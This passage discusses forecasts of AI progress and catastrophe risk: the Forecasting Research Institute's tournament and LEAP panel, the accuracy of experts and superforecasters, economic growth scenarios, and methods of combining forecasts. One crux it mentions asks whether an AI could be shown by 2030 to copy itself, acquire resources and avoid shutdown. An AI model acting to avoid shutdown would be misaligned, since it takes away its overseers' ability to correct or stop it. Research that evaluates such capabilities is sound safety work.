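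Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. For example, suppose a participant who puts the risk at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is, is still 25%:

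0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A crux doesn't change what the participant expects to believe on average, but the answer can still move them a long way.

One of the best cruxes for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would worry the sceptics more, and a "no" after several more years of progress would reassure the concerned group. But the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of their disagreement was about things they did not expect to learn by 2030.

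The groups agreed much more about the longer term. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, counting large falls in population or well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

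The groups also started from different reference classes. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way 15 years earlier. People who choose different reference classes can understand each other and still disagree. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

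Rosenberg and colleagues picked participants because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The figures of 0.12% and 20% are therefore not good estimates of what superforecasters or AI experts think in general. The study is more useful as evidence about why people with such different views continue to disagree.

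### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (September 2025) covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had answers by then. The total of 172 probably counts each date within a question separately. The institute compared the forecasts with outcomes on four measures of AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

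| Measure | What it tests | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including history, law and medicine | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Answering multiple-choice questions about long texts that readers can't answer reliably by skimming | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reaching gold-medal level on six hard problems for the world's best school students, which an AI did in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

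The experts gave these results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' answers have an average Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly, though the superforecasters did worse.

When the institute first published the tournament's results, it reported little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for the three benchmarks in 2030. Both findings can be true, because two groups can have similar central forecasts while one gives a higher probability to unusually fast progress, as the experts seem to have done.

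The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, which both groups expected to advance faster than it did. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but they captured 0.01 million. The experts also expected more technological change than the superforecasters did in AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate.

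Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a comparison group of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

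Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Accuracy on such questions may be weak evidence of who can foresee a sudden change.

The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose someone starts with even odds on which group understood AI progress better. Each result multiplies the odds in favour of the experts by the ratio between the two groups' probabilities, which is 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the olympiad. Multiplying all four gives odds of about 65 to 1. But this assumes the results are independent, when they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise, the odds are only between 2 and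 4 to 1.

### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This does not show that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, which can hide a real relationship. The participants were also too similar in accuracy for any relationship to show clearly. The score combined questions about AI with others about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so someone could be unusually good at forecasting AI and still rank in the middle.

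The result undermines a common argument for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates, that superforecasters have the best record. Their record comes mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics, and they did worse than the experts on AI progress. The result also weakens the case for giving extra weight to people with high reciprocal scores. Hadshar notes some evidence that those scores correlate with short-term accuracy, but in the tournament short-term accuracy did not correlate with any particular view of the risk.

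The experts' smaller errors on AI progress don't confirm their 3% estimate for extinction either. In the follow-up study, the sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, but their probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100. Benchmark scores can show that AI is improving faster than someone expected, but not whether an AI would want to harm people or could overcome their defences. Anyone who raises a risk estimate because forecasters underestimated benchmark progress needs a further argument that faster progress makes disaster more likely, for example because it leaves less time for safety research.

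The institute has since started a standing panel that forecasts AI more regularly, and the next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but otherwise it will be only very weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by 99 to 91.

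## A standing panel of experts, forecasters and the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecasts AI progress and its effects for the Forecasting Research Institute about once a month. The institute launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. By July 2026 it had completed ten rounds of questions, which it calls waves. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

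| Expert group | Members | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy specialists | 119 | Many work at think tanks and research groups such as RAND, Brookings and Epoch AI |

The institute looked for people with standing in their fields, such as heavily cited scientists and prominent economists. Policy specialists make up more than a third of the experts. A LEAP median therefore reflects the views of this panel, not those of a whole profession.

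The mix of experts seems to have mattered little in the first three waves. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than the other groups, and industry staff were not noticeably more optimistic. But modest differences can be hard to detect between groups of about 70 people who disagree widely among themselves, and most of the industry members work outside the five leading companies.

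Most people in the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights the group's answers to match the American population, which corrects for characteristics such as age but not for an unusual willingness to answer long questionnaires.

### What repeated questions add

When AI Impacts finds that opinion has changed between rounds, part of the change may come from different people replying. The institute can compare each panelist's answer with their earlier one.

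It did this for the first time in April and May 2026, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The repeated question used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists gave probabilities for the level AI would reach by 2040.

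Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Although the averages rose only slightly, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Two surveys of different people would have shown the rise in the averages but not how many people lowered their forecasts.

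The comparison covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about two thirds of the number at launch. If people who expect less from AI are more likely to lose interest and drop out, the remaining panel will gradually come to expect more from AI even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing the same people's answers removes that error from the measured change, but not from the medians in later waves.

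The panel answers new questions every month, which gives each panelist a track record and should build up evidence about accuracy faster than the 2022 tournament did. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and produced 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

### Experts, the public and the heads of AI companies

The public expected less from AI than the experts did on most questions in the first three waves, which the institute ran in 2025. The table gives some of the larger differences.

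| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 (4.1% in November 2024) | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars by the end of 2030 (0.27% in late 2024) | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that comes from drugs discovered by AI | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 | 63% | 43% |

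The public's median implied less progress than the experts' median in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%. In the rest, the two were statistically indistinguishable. These percentages compare medians, and individual views in the two groups overlap far more. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a randomly chosen expert was only 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means 50%, the expert would expect faster progress in about 58 of every 100 such pairs.

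Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and usually expected less progress when they didn't. For self-driving cars, their median was 8% of trips.

The experts disagreed more with one another than with either of the other groups. Asked how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open question in mathematics with a million-dollar prize) by 2040, a quarter of them said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. The median expert expected 25% of drug sales to come from drugs discovered by AI, but the most optimistic quarter expected at least 50% and the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

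The heads of the AI companies expected much faster change. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it would take five to ten years, possibly nearer five. Amodei also said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by the past trend.

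These comparisons are rough because the company heads were making public statements, and nobody had given them a definition or asked for a probability. Someone who says unemployment "could" reach 20% may still think it probably won't. The company heads have seen more unreleased technology than most of the panel, but they also benefit when investors believe them.

### A share of votes is not a probability

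The launch post also compared the company heads' predictions with a result that the institute later had to reword. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks and outperforms every human software engineer. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened.

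The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these as the chances that the scenarios would happen. In November 2025, a reader on the EA Forum objected that panelists had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. The reader pointed out that predicting a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

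Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid", because some people will disagree about what they have seen. If it doesn't happen, she expects 5% to choose it anyway. The average share she expects is

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5% = 27.5%

She thinks progress probably won't be rapid, so the single most likely share is 5%. She could therefore reasonably write 5% or 27.5%, even though her probability of rapid progress is 30%. The institute scores this question by squared error, which makes 27.5% the better answer, but 5% would be better if it used absolute error.

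The published 23% can't be turned back into a probability without knowing what panelists expected of one another. If everyone gave the average share they expected, the probability would be

(23% − share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't happen) / (share choosing it if it does − share choosing it if it doesn't)

| Share expected to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share expected to choose it otherwise | Implied probability of rapid progress |
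|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 0% | 29% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The original report would have been right only in the first row, which requires a panel that is unanimous and never mistaken.

The blogger titotal took up the objection and doubted that many panelists had done such a calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster said he had simply given his own probability. Because panelists may have answered different questions, the result is hard to interpret even when it is labeled correctly.

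The institute accepted the criticism, and by early December it had changed both the report and the launch post. The corrected *Introducing LEAP* says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The error affected one of 18 questions, but that question was among the few about AI progress as a whole, and people tend to quote figures like the original "23% chance" without reading further.

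The institute asked panelists to forecast the panel's own vote because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, and no measurement will settle it. A vote gives a definite result, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. Reciprocal scoring addressed the same problem in the 2022 tournament. But each answer to the institute's question combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. titotal suggested separating them by asking first for the panelist's own probability of rapid progress, and then for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. Most readers want the first answer, but only the second could be scored.

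The same reader also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" as the nearest option, and the list of scenarios may have made fast progress seem more normal. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

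### AGI by 2050, if the panel agrees that it exists

In the wave of April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This is a single event, so the answers really are probabilities, although they concern the panel's agreement as well as the technology. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

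- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their 50% date was 2047.

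The condition makes the dates earlier. For someone with the experts' median answers, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that happens in 2057 or 2058. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

AI Impacts' surveys gave earlier dates, 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the 2024 round, for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That milestone includes physical work and limits cost, so in most respects it should be harder to reach. Other differences must therefore explain the LEAP experts' later date. The LEAP panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, and it might take years to agree that AGI had arrived. AI Impacts also told its respondents to assume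 no major disruption to science, and it combined their answers differently.

A vote in 2050 is also partly hypothetical, because the institute plans to run the panel for only three years. Panelists had to guess who would vote and how strictly those voters would apply the definition.

### Catastrophe and benefits under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about disasters in the next wave, in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

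| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Many panelists wrote that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

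Neither row is the panel's overall estimate, which would require a figure for moderate progress and a probability for each scenario. The 23% and 28% from the first wave can't be used here because they are predicted votes. In the 2022 tournament, which used a similar definition but no scenarios, the median AI expert gave 12% by 2100. The LEAP experts' median is lower, even if progress is rapid. The 2022 figure came from a small group of AI specialists, many of whom probably joined because they already worked on extreme risks.

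Experts and superforecasters both thought a smaller disaster was likely. The institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. In 2022, superforecasters had been far more sceptical than AI experts about catastrophe and extinction, but their higher figure here shows that they are not simply less worried about AI than experts are.

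The most recent published wave, from June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would soon cut these deaths, because poverty and weak health systems keep them high. The median expert also expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid one.

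Life satisfaction hardly changes in the forecasts. The world average in 2025 was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and most medians for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6 however fast AI advanced. Panelists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the average much.

All of these forecasts compare worlds that may differ in more than AI progress. A world with rapid progress by 2030 probably also has more investment and perhaps looser regulation, and a panelist's answer includes their effects too. A government therefore can't assume that slowing AI down would produce the outcomes forecast for slow progress.

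### Early evidence on accuracy

The panel has already underestimated AI on a programming test. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked it to predict the best score any AI system would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute's report, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

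The score came from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader noted that the four best models when the question was asked had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore added only two to the number that AI could solve.

Luck could account for part of the jump. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem independently, it would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The best of five such models would do so about 22% of the time. But the institute asked for the highest score any system would reach, so forecasters should have allowed for a lucky result. The 2026 forecast was clearly too low for that question, but its error is weaker evidence that the experts misjudged how good AI was at programming.

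A forecast about longer tasks may turn out the same way. METR measures how long a software task can be, in the time a human expert would take, before an AI's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the April 2026 wave opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the wave closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already close to the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

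A third case is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would effectively max out the test by the end of 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026 after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The result may not settle the panel's question, which has its own criteria, but it came more than four years before the deadline.

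The errors in these cases all run in the same direction, but the cases all concern what AI can do in controlled tests, and questions of that kind tend to be answered first. The forecasts about work hours, taxis and drug sales also depend on how quickly people adopt the technology. Experts who underestimate test scores could still overestimate adoption, much as the 2022 experts were too optimistic about climate technology.

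### What a forecast date leaves out

In February 2026 the institute published forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to how the forecasts had been described, though the dates were correct. Many superforecasters who expected an early AI win had also written that it would mean little. The human score to beat comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, which suit machines. New AI systems also get a fresh attempt every two weeks,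 so one may eventually beat the human score by luck.

The institute included these doubts in its full report, but in its blog post it said only that people debated the significance of the achievement. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and not every superforecaster it quotes thought the test was easy for AI. One expected the last part of the improvement to be "brutally hard". But its objection is fair, because predicting that AI will pass a particular test by 2028 is different from predicting that it will forecast better than people. Readers can tell which a panelist believes only from the written explanations.

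### Economists on growth if AI progress is rapid

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used similar scenarios in a separate survey about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who took part.

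On average, the economists gave a 38.6% probability to slow progress by 2030, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. As in LEAP, they were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, but this time the researchers asked for probabilities.

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in the American economy, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030.

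| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy that grows by 2.5% a year is 64% larger after 20 years. At 3.5% it nearly doubles, and at 5.3% it almost triples. The economists' rapid scenario brings large gains, but the United States grew at similar rates after the Second World War. In that scenario, the economists also expect the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall.

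The economists expected only an extra percentage point of growth in the rapid scenario, even though it describes AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios concern what AI *can* do, and the economists doubted that businesses would adopt it quickly. They cited an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and how slowly earlier technologies had changed the economy. The comparison with earlier technologies is an outside-view argument, and it depends on AI resembling them. The economists were also uncertain, and their median range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it.

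Each person gave both scenario probabilities and a growth forecast for each scenario, so Karger and colleagues could separate disagreement about how likely a scenario is from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in it. If two economists both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If they instead agree on a 15% chance but expect 3% and 10% growth in that scenario, their forecasts differ by about one point. In the survey, most of the disagreement about the long run was about growth within scenarios. Learning how fast AI will improve would therefore leave much of the disagreement about its economic effects unresolved.

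## Combining many forecasts into one number

AI Impacts averages its respondents' forecasts, while the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports the median. The choice of method hardly matters when the forecasts are close together. But estimates of AI risk often range from below 1% to 50% or more, and different methods can then give very different results.

### Why averages do well

Suppose five people put the chance of an AI disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Their mean is 15.6%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the five people's Brier scores average 0.059 and the mean forecast scores 0.024. If it does happen, the figures are 0.747 and 0.712. Lower scores are better, so the mean forecast wins by 0.034 in both cases. This gap always equals the variance of the answers (their average squared distance from the mean), so a mean forecast can't score worse than its contributors do on average,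 and its advantage grows as their answers spread out.

The three people with the lowest estimates will score better than the mean if there is no disaster, and the two with the highest will if there is one. The mean is still useful because nobody knows in advance which group will score better.

### Three kinds of average

The median of the five answers is 5%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). It then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

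(1/99 × 2/98 × 5/95 × 20/80 × 50/50)^(1/5) ≈ 0.077

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.077 / 1.077, or about 7.2%. If the answers were 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the three rules would give 53%, 50% and 53%, so the choice of rule would make little difference.

The table shows what happens when one of the original five people changes their answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
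|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 15.6% | 5% | 7.2% |
| The lowest becomes 0.01% | 15.4% | 5% | 3.0% |
| The highest becomes 90% | 23.6% | 5% | 10.7% |

The mean is suitable when one of the forecasters is right but nobody knows which. Suppose one surveyor says a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in three million, but it would still be sensible to sleep elsewhere. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who trusts two experts equally, one of whom says 10% and the other 1%. It recommends the mean (5.5%) over the geometric mean of odds (3.2%).

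The weakness of the mean is that it barely responds to very low estimates. If the person who said 1% lowers their estimate to 0.01% on good evidence, the mean falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

The geometric mean of odds treats everyone's answer as evidence and handles new evidence consistently. If all five people learn something that they agree should triple the odds, the geometric mean of odds gives 19% whether they update before or after combining their answers. The mean gives 28% if they update first and 36% if they combine first. However, a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero regardless of the other answers, which is a problem for surveys in which some people type 0% to mean "very unlikely".

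The median limits the effect of careless answers because it doesn't depend on how far away the extreme ones are. It limits the effect of well-informed minorities for the same reason. If the two most worried people in the example had proof that disaster was certain and answered 100%, the median would still be 5%.

### How the rules did on resolved questions

Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared the rules using 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the mean or the median. Seaver (1978) had found little difference between the mean and the geometric mean when 11 groups of four people answered general-knowledge questions. But all of their probabilities were between 5% and 95%, where the two rules give similar results.

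A larger comparison uses 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where anyone can make forecasts and build a track record. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The answer turned out to be "yes" for 36% of the questions, and someone who answered 36% to every one would have scored 0.230. All three averages did much better, and giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the type of average.

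These results favour the geometric mean of odds for ordinary questions. They are weak evidence about how to combine forecasts of rare disasters, because a forecast of 1% gets almost the same Brier score as one of 0.01%.

### Extremizing

Extremizing moves a combined probability further from 50% to correct for the possibility that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each learns a different fact that doubles the odds of some event. Each now says 67%, so any average of their answers is also 67%. Someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds by eight and say 89%.

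Raising the combined odds to a power corrects for this. The right power here is three, because 2³ = 8. If all three people had learned the same fact, 67% would already be correct and the power should be one, so the right power depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

On the questions Satopää and colleagues studied, the extremized geometric mean of odds did best. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for the extremizing power that performs best in the worst case, assuming that each new forecaster adds less information than the one before. For large groups, this power approaches the square root of three, about 1.73. Their proof is about estimates of quantities, so it does not directly cover odds, and Neyman has said that data should settle which power to use.

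On the 899 Metaculus questions, a power of 1.55 improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, though 1.55 was identified as the best power only in hindsight. In an earlier test on 847 Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made almost no difference to the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

In the five-person example, raising the odds of 0.077 to the power of 1.5 gives 0.021, which lowers the estimate from 7.2% to about 2.1%. A power of 2.5 would lower it to 0.16%.

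### Why extremizing suits AI risk badly

Extremizing is meant to combine separate pieces of evidence. A forecaster of geopolitical events may know something that the others don't, such as what local newspapers in one country are reporting. People who forecast AI risk have less separate evidence to combine, because they have mostly read the same arguments and seen the same test results. The sceptics and worried experts whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together still disagreed after they understood each other's case. Staff at AI companies who have seen unreleased systems do have evidence that other forecasters lack.

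The starting point matters even more. Raising odds to a power assumes that everyone started from 50%, and few people start by thinking an AI disaster is as likely as not. If the five people started from 2% instead, a combined estimate of 7.2% means that their evidence has raised the probability, and extremizing should raise it further. The starting odds are 0.0204, so the calculation becomes

0.0204 × (0.077 / 0.0204)^1.5 ≈ 0.15

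which is a probability of about 13%. The same five answers and the same power therefore give either 2.1% or 13%, depending on the assumed starting point. On Metaculus, extremizing away from 36% instead of 50% improved the Brier score to 0.106, but no past AI catastrophes exist from which to work out the right starting point or power.

For AI risk, it is better to leave the combined figure unadjusted and report more than one average, as AI Impacts does when it gives both a mean and a median. A large gap between the two is a sign that a minority gave much higher answers than the rest.

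### How much 1,580 opinions are worth

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If every pair of forecasters' errors has correlation r, then n opinions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.2, the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey are worth 1,580 / 316.8, or about five.

| Number of opinions | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
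|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is r, averaging their forecasts reduces error no more than averaging 1/r independent forecasts would, however many people answer. Suppose one researcher's forecast of a date is typically wrong by 20 years. The average of 1,580 such forecasts would typically be wrong by about six months if their errors were independent, but by about nine years if r were 0.2.

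Nobody knows the real correlation for AI forecasts, so 0.2 is only an illustration. The real correlation is unlikely to be near zero, because researchers read the same papers and react to the same product launches. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on all four AI measures.

A large survey is still useful for finding out what researchers think. With 1,580 answers, AI Impacts can detect small changes in opinion and compare different question wordings. But the narrow margin of error applies only to the estimate of researchers' average opinion, which could itself be wrong.

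### How Metaculus forms its forecast

Metaculus publishes a "community prediction" for each question, which is the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. The figure responds when many people change their minds, but one outlier doesn't move it much. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers don't influence the rest. It also excludes forecasts by bots unless otherwise specified for a question. Metaculus explains that individual biases tend to balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

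Until November 2024 the site also maintained a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with better records. This was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary community prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. For a wider set of questions, a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives scores of 0.122 and 0.127.

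### What the two AGI questions require

People often quote two Metaculus questions as forecasts of AGI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation;
- answer Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
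- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. The system must also assemble a model car and reach specified scores on tests of knowledge and programming.

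The table shows how the medians have changed. The figure for February 2026 comes from Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised, Tested*, and the others come from Metaculus.

| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
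| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

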